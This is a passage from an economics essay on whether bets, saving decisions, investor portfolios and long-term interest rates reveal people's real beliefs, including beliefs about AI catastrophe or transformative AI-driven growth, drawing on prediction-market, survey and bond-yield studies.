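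Having to wait for the money also distorts prices. For months in 2025, traders on the exchange Polymarket could pay about 96 cents for a contract that paid $1 if Jesus Christ did *not* return that year. Probably few of them thought the Second Coming was 4% likely. Gebele and Matthes (2026) explain in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* that the buyer earned about 4.2% for tying up money for most of a year, so the price is what a nearly certain but delayed dollar should cost. They model the price as the probability multiplied by a discount that grows with the wait. The discount averaged between 3% and 7% a year, depending on how they estimated it. Nearly certain contracts tended to look more underpriced the longer they had left to run, and correcting for the discount removed 48% to 88% of this effect.

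A long wait for the payout also keeps people from correcting a price they think is wrong. In Maresca's example, a trader who thinks a 50-cent contract has a 60% chance of winning expects to make 10 cents, whether the event is tomorrow or in five years. Over five years, 50 cents in a bond paying 4% would grow to almost 61 cents without any risk. So she doesn't buy the five-year contract, and its price doesn't reflect her belief. Maresca cites a 2013 study by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen that estimated the resulting bias at 5 to 11 percentage points, but his own simulation produced less than one point. Part of the difference may be because his simulated traders all had the same information at both horizons, whereas real traders usually know less about distant events. Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on some or all open positions, and in the simulation, paying interest removed 83% of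 the accuracy loss.

Polymarket has reported that its prices are 90% accurate a month ahead, counting a price as correct if it is on the right side of 50 cents. But 74% of its markets resolve No, so always predicting No would be right 74% of the time. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) examines 208 wars, strikes and similar events that did happen, and finds that prices were on the right side for only 56% of them a day before the first report. Those prices may still have been right, since events priced at 20 cents should happen a fifth of the time. But such a price is easy to misread. A week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, a contract on a strike by that date cost 20 cents, while one on a strike by the end of the year cost 75 cents. Traders expected a strike and doubted only that it would happen so soon.

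### "A tax on bullshit"

Some economists think that people should bet on their public claims. In 2012 Nate Silver, whose election model favoured Barack Obama, offered one of his critics a bet, and the public editor of *The New York Times*, which ran his blog, objected. The economist Alex Tabarrok defended Silver in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), on the blog Marginal Revolution, arguing that commentators normally lose nothing by exaggerating but can lose money if they bet on what they say.

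Tabarrok went further, in a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market*. He wanted the newspaper to bet part of Silver's salary at the odds his model implied, choosing the side at random and telling him which side only after the election. If the bet is on a $1 contract, Silver's average winnings are zero whatever he forecasts, because he is as likely to be on the side that gains from a false forecast as on the side that loses. But his winnings vary least if he states his true credence. The scheme would therefore give a pundit a reason to be honest only if he dislikes risk.

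Bryan Caplan, another economist, wrote on Econlib (2013) that he, Tabarrok and Robin Hanson were defending the claim that bets are a very good way to find out what people really think and who is right. These are separate claims, because taking a bet is evidence of what someone believes and winning it is evidence that the belief was accurate. Caplan later conceded on Econlib (2017) that a single win proves little, but argued that a record like his own 14 wins out of 14 is telling. If he had a 50% chance of winning each bet, luck would produce that record about once in 16,000 tries. If he bet only on things that any informed person thought 95% likely, he would win all 14 almost half the time, so the record can't be judged without the odds.

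Tyler Cowen, who writes *Marginal Revolution* with Tabarrok, feared that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas, and said that people's investments are their real bets. Caplan answered on Econlib that a portfolio is a bet on a few questions at once. In another Econlib post, he imagined someone who predicts that unemployment will fall to 4%. If investors already expect this, share prices already reflect it, and she has no reason to buy shares. This seems right, and it applies to prediction markets too. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely has no reason to trade when the price is 70 cents.

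When somebody asked why supporters of betting don't bet more, Caplan tweeted that getting people who are wrong to bet is "like pulling teeth" (Econlib, 2013). He seems to assume that people refuse to bet because they secretly doubt what they say, but they may have other reasons.

People may decline to bet on something they believe because they fear that the other side knows more. Suppose a woman honestly says that a claim is 70% likely, and a stranger offers her an even bet against it. If such offers are three times as common when the claim is false, because some strangers know that it is, her odds should fall from 7:3 to 7:9, or about 44%, and she should decline. This fear is reasonable given reports, cited by Fan and colleagues, that six new Polymarket accounts made about $1.2 million from bets placed in the hours before the strike on Iran. Economists have proved that perfectly rational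 traders who started with the same beliefs would never bet with each other, since each would learn too much from the other's willingness to bet.

Many bets are also not worth the trouble. A man who is 60% confident can expect to make $20 from an even bet of $100, but he must agree on terms, find a judge and perhaps chase a stranger for payment years later. The law or his employer may forbid the bet, as the law did for election contracts on Kalshi until a month before the 2024 vote. He may also think gambling is wrong. A famous person receives more challenges than she can accept, and Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, suspects this is part of Cowen's reluctance. Dourado also thinks people take pride in betting, so accepting a bet may overstate a belief.

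Most people turn down most bets whatever they believe, so a refusal is usually weak evidence that someone is insincere. The evidence gets stronger as the terms of the bet improve. Someone who says she is 99% sure of a claim but refuses an even $1,000 bet on it gives up an expected $980 by her own estimate. She might still refuse because she fears that a stranger offering the bet knows more than she does, but that wouldn't explain refusing a friend who plainly knows less.

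### Betting on the end of the world

In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan describes a 2017 bet with Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI will destroy humanity. Caplan paid $100 upfront because winnings would be useless after the end of the world. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still walking on the Earth's surface then.

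Let d be Yudkowsky's credence that AI will end the world before the bet comes due in 2030. He gets $100 for certain and must pay $200 with probability 1 − d. If he values a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar now, he expects to gain when 100 > 200(1 − d), or when d is above 0.5, so the bet is at even odds.

But most people would rather have money sooner. If Yudkowsky discounts later dollars at a rate r per year, even when he is sure of being alive to spend them, he gains over the 13 years when

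d > 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2

At a rate of 2% the threshold is 35%, and at 4% it is 17%. At 5.5%, $100 doubles in 13 years and the threshold is zero, so someone that impatient would take the deal even without expecting a catastrophe. Caplan says he thinks of the deal mainly as a bet that inflation-adjusted interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

The bet is in effect a loan, which makes it weak evidence of how likely either man thought doom was. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 from a bank at 3% above inflation, he would do better to borrow there than to take the bet, however likely he thought doom was, because he would have to repay either lender only if the world survived, and he would owe the bank less. If Caplan would otherwise have saved the $100 until 2030, he should take the bet even if he privately thought doom was likely, because doom would make his savings as useless as his winnings. He remarks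 that he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause.

The risk that the loser won't pay lowers the implied odds further. The debt could go unpaid without any dishonesty, since under the terms Yudkowsky's heir takes it on only if he or she inherits more than $200 from him. With an 80% chance of payment if the world survives, Caplan's expected return falls from 5.5% to 3.7% a year, and Yudkowsky's threshold, at a discount rate of 2%, falls from 35% to 19%. The terms also include another motive, which may be partly a joke. Yudkowsky wanted Caplan, who had never lost a bet, to bet on the world's survival so that it would survive.

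In 2026 Caplan made a similar bet with Greg Colbourn, who shares Yudkowsky's fears. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here at the start of 2030 (Caplan, 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Doubling in less than four years means an annual interest rate of at least 19%. A discount rate of 2% lowers the break-even probability of doom only from 50% to about 46%, so impatience is a much less likely explanation here. But anyone who can borrow more cheaply elsewhere needs a further reason to accept, such as wanting to show publicly that he is serious. As with Camping's followers, appearing sincere costs little, since even a complete sceptic in Colbourn's position would lose only $250 after inflation.

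Caplan adds that he has never met anyone expecting AI to kill everybody who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. He thinks they obviously would if they took their view seriously. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom by 2030. But someone who puts the chance at 20% has, by their own estimate, an 80% chance of living to repay the debt, and many of the payments on an ordinary loan fall due before the predicted date.

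## Household saving and investment

Caplan expects people who fear AI to borrow and spend. Few people can borrow heavily, but most people with an income decide how much of it to save. Someone who doubts that she will be alive to spend the money has less reason to save it. Unlike a bet, saving doesn't require anyone to take the other side, and the sums are often far larger than an experimenter could pay.

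Suppose a woman earns £100,000 during her working life and must divide it between those years and her old age. Her credence that she will reach old age is p. She has no other income, earns no interest after inflation and doesn't want to leave money to anyone. If Bernoulli's logarithm describes her and she saves S thousand pounds, her expected utility is

EU(S) = ln(100 − S) + p ln(S)

It is highest when another pound spent now is worth as much to her as another pound saved, which means that 1/(100 − S) = p/S. Solving for S gives

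S = 100p / (1 + p)

She should save £48,700 if p is 0.95 and £41,200 if it is 0.7. The table also gives the answer for a more cautious woman, whose relative risk aversion is 4 instead of 1.

| Credence in reaching old age | Saving with logarithmic utility | Saving if more cautious |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | £48,700 | £49,700 |
| 0.7 | £41,200 | £47,800 |
| 0.5 | £33,300 | £45,700 |
| 0.1 | £9,100 | £36,000 |

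The cautious woman saves almost as much when her credence in reaching old age is 0.7 as when it is 0.95, because being poor in old age would be so bad for her that she guards against it even if she may not live that long. An observer who sees someone save £41,200 would infer a credence of 0.7 if they assume logarithmic utility, but only 0.24 if they assume the saver is the cautious type. The saver may also be nearly sure of reaching old age but care less about it than about the present.

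### Fear of nuclear war

During the Cold War, many Americans told pollsters that they expected a world war. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) proposed that fear of nuclear war had reduced American saving since 1945. He added measures of the perceived threat to a standard equation for the saving rate. One measure was the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets closer to midnight when its experts think the danger has grown.

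The clock reflects what experts think, and most savers are not experts. Russett and his colleagues therefore combined it with a long series of public opinion polls in *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings* (1994). They found that expectations of war significantly reduced saving in much of the period from 1948 to 1993.

Comparisons between countries point the same way. A grant description on Grantome, a database of research funding, says that Americans had exceptionally high expectations of nuclear war and one of the lowest saving rates in the industrialised world, and that earlier research supported a link, but not conclusively. That caution is right, since Americans also differ from Germans or Japanese in their pensions, taxes and how easily they can borrow, and there are too few rich countries to separate all of these influences. Comparing one country at different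 times avoids some of the problem, but interest rates and share prices change over the decades along with the fear of war.

Surveys of individuals are better evidence, because people in the same country at the same time face much the same interest rates and pension rules. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. Fear of war had been falling for years by then. In a Gallup poll at the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher, and by 1989 29% did. Russett and Slemrod found that people who were more afraid of nuclear war were more likely to be drawing down their savings than adding to them, compared with people who were less afraid, and planned to save less relative to what they were already saving.

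These relationships were statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but a significant effect can still be small. Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics, so the result doesn't just reflect poor or anxious people worrying about war and saving little. But they couldn't control for everything. Someone who rarely thinks about the future, for example, might save nothing and also give a careless, gloomy answer about war. The surveys are decent evidence that some people saved less because they feared war, but they don't reliably show how much less.

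### Mistaken beliefs about survival

Beliefs about ordinary death are easier to study than beliefs about nuclear war, because actuaries know how likely ordinary death is. In *YOLO*, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found that young people underestimate their chances of survival and old people overestimate theirs. An earlier version gives the example of a 28-year-old man who has a 99.4% chance of living another five years but thinks it is 92.8%, and a 68-year-old who has a 71.4% chance of reaching 78 but thinks it is 82.4%. In another draft, they attribute the errors to the causes of death that come most readily to mind at each age.

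The young man thinks he is twelve times as likely to die within five years as he really is, though his error looks small. His answer implies a risk of about 1.5% a year. If he expected that risk to last, he would give himself only a 55% chance of reaching 68. An economist who assumed the young man knew the true risk would see him saving little and conclude that he was impatient.

Heimer and colleagues put people's stated survival chances into a standard model of saving over a lifetime. In this model, young people save 26% less and retired people spend their savings 27% more slowly than in the same model with the true chances. It also fits data on actual spending 88% better. These figures assume that people act on the chances they state. The better fit supports that assumption, but a wish to leave money to one's children or a fear of medical bills would also make retired people spend slowly.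 Heimer and colleagues also compare individuals and find that survival beliefs correlate with how much people save, which is more direct evidence that people act on those beliefs.

### What investors expect and what they own

Economists can learn more by matching survey answers to account records than by relying on people's own descriptions of their saving. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021) did this in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* with clients of Vanguard, one of the world's largest investment companies. Vanguard surveyed clients every two months from February 2017 and had 46,419 responses by June 2020. The average respondent was about 60 and had $520,000 at Vanguard, two thirds of it in shares. Nobody was paid for answering. Fewer than one in twenty of the clients Vanguard contacted responded to the first invitation, so the sample probably overrepresents people who take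 an interest in the stock market.

Survey respondents gave the return they expected from American shares over the next year. About a tenth of the answers were −1% or lower, and about a tenth were 10% or higher. Giglio and colleagues found that each extra percentage point of expected return went with 0.69 percentage points more of the portfolio in shares, after adjusting for age, sex, region and wealth. So an investor who expected to gain 10% typically had a share of her portfolio in stocks only about 8 percentage points higher than one who expected to lose 1%.

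This is a much weaker response than standard theory recommends. In a model that the economist Robert Merton published in 1969, an investor should put this fraction of her money in shares:

(expected return on shares − return on a safe asset) / (γ × variance of the return on shares)

Here γ is the investor's relative risk aversion. As with the Kelly criterion, she stakes more when she expects a bigger advantage. The yearly return on shares has had a standard deviation of about 20%, so its variance is about 0.04. If γ is 4, each extra percentage point of expected return should raise the percentage of her portfolio held in shares by 1/(4 × 0.04), or 6.25, points. If γ is 6, it should raise it by about 4.2 points. The investors changed their holdings by between a ninth and a sixth as much as these figures imply.

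Extreme caution probably doesn't explain the weak response, because these investors kept 67.5% of their money in shares. That explanation would require a risk aversion (γ) of 36, and someone that cautious who expected shares to beat a safe asset by 6 percentage points a year would keep only about 4% of her money in them.

### How noise hides a link between belief and action

Another possibility is that the survey answers are noisy. Let b be an investor's true expectation, and suppose that she reports x = b + e, where e is a random error unrelated to anything else. Her shareholding is a = βb + u, where β is the true effect of belief on action and u stands for all the other influences on her portfolio. An economist who can see only a and x draws the best-fitting line through them. The slope of that line is the covariance of a and x divided by the variance of x. Since e and u are unrelated to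 b and to each other, this is

estimated slope = β × Var(b) / (Var(b) + Var(e))

The fraction on the right is the share of the variation in reports that reflects real differences in belief. If half of the variation is noise, the estimated slope is half the true one. Many of the people who report very high expectations actually have ordinary expectations, and ordinary portfolios to match, but erred upward in their reports. Optimism therefore seems to matter less than it does. Noise in the portfolios themselves, which is part of u, makes the relationship harder to detect but doesn't lower the estimated slope.

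A second measure of the same belief can correct for this noise. The Vanguard survey also asked people how likely the return was to fall in each of five ranges, and Giglio and colleagues calculated a second expected return from the answers. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.49, although people answered both questions within a few minutes. If the errors in the two are independent, whatever the measures have in common comes from the true belief. Using only this common part raised the estimated slope from 0.69 to 1.18, which implies that roughly 40% of the variation in the direct answers was noise.

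The corrected slope is still far below 4.2. The correction is too small if people make the same mistake in both answers, but noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Noise would have to make up 89% of the variation in the answers to shrink a slope of 6.25 to 0.69. But lasting differences between individuals account for 40% to 60% of the variation in answers to the survey's main questions, and purely random errors don't last from one survey to the next.

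Giglio and colleagues put most of the remaining gap down to things that stop people from acting on their beliefs. One is tax, which investors often have to pay when they sell shares at a profit outside a retirement account. Among investors with both kinds of account, the slope was 1.20 in the taxed accounts and 1.42 in the retirement accounts. It was 0.74 for people who hardly ever traded and 1.76 for those who traded most, and it rose from 0.81 for people with little confidence in their own forecasts to 1.45 for those who were extremely confident. For confident, attentive investors who traded often in untaxed accounts, the slope was 3.6, close to the model's optimal value, but the standard error was 1.3, so the true figure could be anything from about 1 to 6.

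Changes in belief did not predict when people traded. During the stock market crash of March 2020, the average expected return fell by more than four percentage points, but portfolios changed little. Among people who traded, those who expected higher returns were more likely to buy shares, and they bought more. So a portfolio may be evidence of what its owner believed when she last reviewed it, which could have been years ago.

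The weak response isn't limited to those three years. *Investor Beliefs and Expectation Formation* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2025) uses 109,506 responses from data running to June 2025 and reports a corrected slope of 1.10. It also cites research on professional investors, whose holdings rise by 2 to 4 points for each extra point of expected return. The professionals respond more, but their employers' rules restrict what they can buy.

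Vanguard's clients' holdings moved in the direction their stated forecasts implied, but much less than Merton's formula predicts for investors who believe their own forecasts. This does not prove that the clients were insincere. They had little to gain from lying, and a weak link between what people say and what they do is normal even when large sums are at stake.

### Saving for a retirement that AI may prevent

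Some people who expect AI to destroy humanity say they have stopped saving. Tangermann, in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, repeats a report in The Atlantic about Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Soares explained, "I just don't expect the world to be around."

Not saving is weak evidence on its own, because many people don't save. Only 55% of American adults have enough put aside to cover three months of expenses, according to a Federal Reserve survey cited by Fortune. The explanation Soares gave is much stronger evidence, since few people who expect a normal old age would give it. But it is a stated belief. So is his account of his finances, which is a report of his own conduct, like the Florida Republicans' statements that they voted in person.

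If his account is accurate, it implies a high credence. Suppose the woman in the first example will also receive a state pension worth £20,000 in old age. With logarithmic utility, she should now save

S = (100p − 20) / (1 + p)

which reaches zero when p is 0.2. Here p is her credence that she will be alive and that money will still be useful. So if she saves nothing, she must think it at least 80% likely that she won't need the money. The more cautious woman should go on saving until that credence exceeds 99.8%.

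The same arithmetic explains why people who are seriously worried can reasonably keep saving. Without the pension, someone with logarithmic utility and a credence of 0.5 in catastrophe should save a third of her money instead of half, and the cautious woman should save 46%. Their friends might not notice the difference. According to *Rational retirement plans*, an online discussion of the question, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly advises people to save because money will be useful in some futures, even though savings might be useless in both a utopia and a dystopia. The discussion rightly raises the question of what those futures are and how likely they are, since the case for saving depends on p.

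There are also more ordinary reasons to keep saving for retirement. Many American employers enrol their staff in a pension plan automatically, and Giglio and colleagues cite a study in which 89% of such employees still had all their money in the default investment a year later. Some employers also match a worker's contributions dollar for dollar. If she leaves the job with the right to keep the employer's contributions, she can usually withdraw all the money early for a 10% penalty. That leaves her with $1.80 before income tax for each dollar she put in, which is a good deal even if she expects the world to end in ten years.

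Other people think saving will become pointless because AI will make everyone rich. In January 2026, Elon Musk told podcast listeners not to worry about saving for retirement because "it won't matter" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). HousingWire quotes him at greater length, including the condition "if any of the things that we said are true". By July he was saying that money would be irrelevant by 2036 (Fortune, 2026).

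In between, SpaceX's stock market listing made Elon Musk the world's first trillionaire (Rogelberg, 2026). His shares also give him control of a company he wants to run, so he would have reason to keep them whether or not he expected money to matter in 2036. Keeping them may look hypocritical, but it is weak evidence of what he believes. His advice is weak evidence too, because he will have plenty to live on if it turns out to be wrong. A nurse who stopped paying into her pension because she expected money not to matter would give stronger evidence, since she would be risking poverty in old age.

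The columnist Allison Schrager disagrees with Musk about retirement but is also optimistic about AI. She says in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026) that she has bet money on her optimism by owning shares through an index fund. That is hardly evidence of what she thinks about AI, since millions of people own index funds without having an opinion on AI. A large holding in a few AI companies would be more informative.

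High expectations of AI can also be a reason to save more. Someone who thinks AI will take her job in five years, but that she will still have to pay rent, should save as much as she can. She may also want to own shares in the companies whose AI would replace her. An observer who knows only that she expects AI to change everything can't predict whether she will save more or less.

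## Interest rates as evidence of beliefs about AI

A person's saving depends on her job, pension and taxes as well as on what she expects from AI. Interest rates depend on what everyone saves and borrows, so some of these differences should cancel out. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates would be high if investors expected *transformative AI* soon, meaning AI with a very large and lasting effect on living standards or on human survival. Halperin later told Benzell and Fradkin in the podcast interview *Basil Halperin* that the idea came from his frustration at finding no good long-term betting market on advanced AI.

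The argument is about *real* interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation. Inflation-linked government bonds show these rates fairly directly, because their payments rise with inflation. A bond's *yield* is the yearly return from buying it at today's price and keeping it until the government repays it. When buyers bid the price up, the yield falls.

### Why expecting AI should raise interest rates

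People who expect to be dead in 2040, or so rich that an extra pound will hardly matter to them, have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If enough people feel this way, lenders become scarce and borrowers have to offer them a higher rate. So rates should be high whether investors think AI will make everyone rich or kill everyone. (Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, and even faster growth could lower their price, because investors who expect to be rich care less about distant dividends.)

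But long-term rates were low. The American 30-year real rate was below zero in March 2022 and 1.6% at the end of that year. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors did not put a high probability on transformative AI within the next 30 to 50 years. If the investors were wrong, anyone who knew it could make a lot of money by betting that rates would rise.

A short derivation shows how large the effect should be. Suppose a woman spends C₀ this year and will spend C₁ next year. If she lends £1 at a real rate r, she gives up the utility of one more pound now, written u′(C₀). Next year she gets 1 + r pounds, but only if she is alive. Let d be the probability that everyone dies during the year, and let β be slightly below 1 because she is impatient. She is content with the amount she lends when the loss equals the expected gain:

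u′(C₀) = β(1 − d)(1 + r) × E[u′(C₁)]

Here E means the average weighted by her credences. If her relative risk aversion is γ, an extra pound is worth C^(−γ) to her. When γ is 1, which is Bernoulli's logarithm, doubling her spending halves the value of an extra pound. When γ is 2, doubling it cuts the value to a quarter. Suppose she expects her spending to grow at a rate g, give or take a standard deviation of s, and that the growth rate follows a bell curve. Taking logarithms of both sides then gives, approximately,

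r = ρ + γg + d − ½γ²s²

where ρ is her impatience, −ln β. The rate is therefore impatience, plus risk aversion times growth, plus the yearly risk of extinction, minus a term for uncertainty. Uncertainty lowers the rate because an extra pound is worth most in the years when she is poor, so she saves as a precaution.

The table sets impatience at 1% a year and leaves out uncertainty.

| What people expect | Real rate if γ is 1 | Real rate if γ is 2 |
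|---|---|---|
| 2% growth | 3% | 5% |
| 10% growth | 11% | 21% |
| 2% growth and a 5% yearly risk of extinction | 8% | 10% |
| 10% growth and a 5% yearly risk of extinction | 16% | 26% |

Ordinary ups and downs in growth hardly change these figures. A standard deviation of 2 percentage points lowers the rate by less than 0.1 points even if γ is 2. Uncertainty about the long-run growth rate matters much more, because if growth turns out to be slow, people will be poorer than they expected for decades. For a bond that pays out in h years, the last term becomes ½γ²hs², where s is now the standard deviation of the long-run rate. If γ is 2 and s is 2 points, the yield on a 30-year bond falls by 2.4 points.

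Chow and colleagues also calculated how different AI forecasts would change the 30-year rate. They assumed that transformative AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth to 30% a year. With no chance of such AI, their model gives a rate of 2.8%. A 50% chance of it within five years adds 13 percentage points, and a 50% chance within ten years adds 6.5. A 20% chance by 2043 adds only 1.1 points, and a 10% chance by then adds 0.5.

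Effects as small as the last two would be hard to detect. The model's 2.8% was already 1.2 points above the actual rate at the end of 2022, an error larger than the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said on 31 March 2026 that the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. The rise since 2022 is about what the model predicts if investors went from ruling out transformative AI to giving it a 20% chance by 2043. But Halperin thinks the rise since the pandemic probably has more to do with central banks fighting inflation. He uses the argument only to check the most extreme forecasts, and says even 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates.

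### Do rates rise when people expect growth?

Past data support the link between growth and interest rates, though less strongly than the formula suggests. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, compared ten-year real rates with professional forecasts of growth over the same ten years. In countries with inflation-linked bonds, real rates were about 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra point of expected growth. The difference was 0.19 points in a larger sample, which drew on forecasts for 89 countries. Many of those countries had no inflation-linked bonds, so the economists estimated real rates by subtracting expected inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds.

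Default risk and poor inflation forecasts make the level of real rates hard to measure in many countries, so Chow and colleagues put more trust in changes over time. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. If that ratio held for much larger changes, going from 2% to 10% growth would add 4 points to the rate, half of what the formula gives when γ is 1. Expected growth explained at most 27% of the variation in rates in the countries with inflation-linked bonds and about 1% in the larger sample, so a rate that is a point or two lower than expected could easily have some other cause.

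The paper's June 2026 version also finds higher real rates where expected and actual growth are higher, according to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026). Several earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and real rates.

Nobody has comparable data on extinction. The best evidence Chow and colleagues could find is about individuals. For example, people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This supports the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to have, but can't show how much interest rates would rise if everyone expected to die.

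### Can investors profit from being right?

Chow and colleagues think that a large mistake in bond prices would not last, because so much money would be at stake. If long-term rates should be 3 percentage points higher, investors are overpaying for long-term US government bonds by about $1 trillion. Market prices have also revealed well-kept secrets. In 1954, after the government announced its first hydrogen bomb tests, shares in lithium producers rose by 461% while those of other metal producers stayed flat. The economist Armen Alchian correctly inferred from these prices that the bombs contained lithium, but his employer suppressed his paper on the subject.

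But the people who bought lithium shares could spend their winnings, while an investor who bets on an AI catastrophe may not live to spend hers. Suppose she is 90% sure that AI will kill everyone within ten years, and can stake $100 on interest rates rising. She thinks there is a 9% chance that other investors will come to agree with her well before the end, which would leave her with $160 and time to spend it. There is a 10% chance that no catastrophe happens and the bet leaves her with $80. In the other 81% of cases, everyone dies before rates rise. On average, the bet leaves her about $22 to spend, so she would do better to spend the $100 now.

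An investor who fears an AI catastrophe would have more reason to bet on rising interest rates if she expected other people to notice the danger early. Her bet is therefore evidence of what she thinks other investors will come to believe, as well as what she thinks AI will do. Chow and colleagues accept that a sudden catastrophe could come before prices correct, but regard this as a special case. This problem matters less for an investor who expects fast growth, since she would still be alive to collect her profits. However, she might prefer to buy shares in AI companies, which needn't affect bond yields.

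Chow and colleagues point out that someone who expects doom can also borrow, as Yudkowsky in effect did from Caplan, which doesn't require other people to change their minds. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead in a year, she should keep borrowing as long as the rate is below 100%. This answers the objection in principle, but banks limit how much they lend her, and one person can spend only so much. Her borrowing pushes up interest rates only in proportion to her share of the world's wealth.

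Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin that he thinks of asset prices roughly as an average of people's beliefs weighted by their wealth, as in some models of prediction markets. He also said that people in San Francisco are moving tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars in the belief that transformative AI is close. Yet $300 billion would be less than 2% of the $17 trillion of privately held American government bonds that Chow and colleagues counted. A small, wealthy group could therefore be right about AI without noticeably changing the yield on those bonds.

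### Who gets richer?

The g in the formula is growth in the spending of the people who buy bonds, which may differ from growth in the economy. Suppose a worker keeps her savings in bonds and expects AI to shrink her spending by 1% a year. If γ is 1 and her impatience is 1%, she will lend at a real rate of zero, even if the economy is growing by 10% a year.

In a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, something like this happens to the whole bond market. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return investors get for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6% to over 20%. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, and the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may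 become poorer.

Chow and colleagues originally gave two replies to the worry about inequality. The first is that interest rates depend mostly on the wealthy, so the wishes of a newly rich minority would dominate. Maresca's model is a counterexample, because most of the gains in it go to shareholders who have little effect on the price of safe bonds. The second reply is that the economy could not grow by 30% a year without benefiting almost everyone. That may be true, but it does not cover growth of 11%, which would still transform the world.

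An earlier model by the same economist gives the opposite result. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that each household's share of the work done by AI will depend on how wealthy the household is when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. So expecting AI to replace most workers could push rates far up or close to zero, depending on how people think the gains will be shared.

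Chow and colleagues (2023) discuss two cases in which people who are sure to get richer may still want to save. If people care only about how their spending compares with everyone else's, growth that enriches everybody equally leaves an extra pound as valuable as before. The same is true if AI keeps creating new things to buy. Someone who expects to be able to buy an extra 50 years of healthy life in 2050 has a good reason to save, however rich she will be by then. In both cases, expecting growth would not raise interest rates, although expecting extinction still would.

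### Other forces on interest rates

Borrowing by businesses and governments also affects interest rates. Halperin mentions a bond of about $27 billion that Meta issued, and thinks that companies' borrowing to build data centres is probably raising rates already. This can happen even if lenders don't expect 30% growth, as long as the borrowers expect the data centres to make money.

Silicon Continent, a newsletter on economics, makes the same point about government debt. If a government has a lot of new debt to sell, it must offer buyers a higher rate. For most of the past 75 years, ageing populations, slower growth and rising inequality pushed rates down by making people want to hold more assets. Research from Brookings, an American think tank, estimates that the underlying real rate in advanced economies fell from more than 7% in the early 1980s to somewhere between 0% and 1.2%. A change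 of 6 points is as large as the effect Chow and colleagues calculated for a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years, so an ageing population could hide the effect of quite a strong belief in AI on interest rates.

### What happens to bond yields when a new AI model comes out?

Population ageing and government debt change slowly, so economists can largely avoid these problems by studying how yields move over a few weeks. Andrews and Farboodi looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major AI model. If investors learned something about the future of AI on those dates, yields should have moved more than usual.

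Yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outside testers often had early access. By Chow and colleagues' argument, yields should have risen if the releases made investors expect transformative AI sooner.

Investors respond differently to different releases, since some new models disappoint. Andrews and Farboodi therefore grouped releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict when AI will pass certain tests of general ability. The typical forecast date moved closer in the weeks surrounding 17 releases and further away around 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases, with no reliable change around the other 13.

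Many other things happened in those three years, so the falls could be a coincidence. Andrews and Farboodi tested for this in two ways. First, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and checked how often these produced equally large changes. This test assumes that companies release models at random times within a year, which would be wrong if, say, one company's release made its rivals hurry. So in the second test they kept the real sequence of release dates and shifted the whole record of bond yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. That test needs later data for comparison, so it leaves out releases after early July 2025.

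The table gives the probability of seeing changes at least this large if the releases had no effect on yields. These probabilities are adjusted because Andrews and Farboodi examined many kinds of bond, which gave them more chances to find an apparent effect by luck.

| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
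| All | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Good news about AI progress | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Good news about AI progress | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Bad news about AI progress | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Bad news about AI progress | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

This is fairly good evidence that something happened around the good-news releases. The evidence is weaker with the 30-day window, which Andrews and Farboodi say they prefer, but this is not surprising because a longer window picks up more unrelated news.

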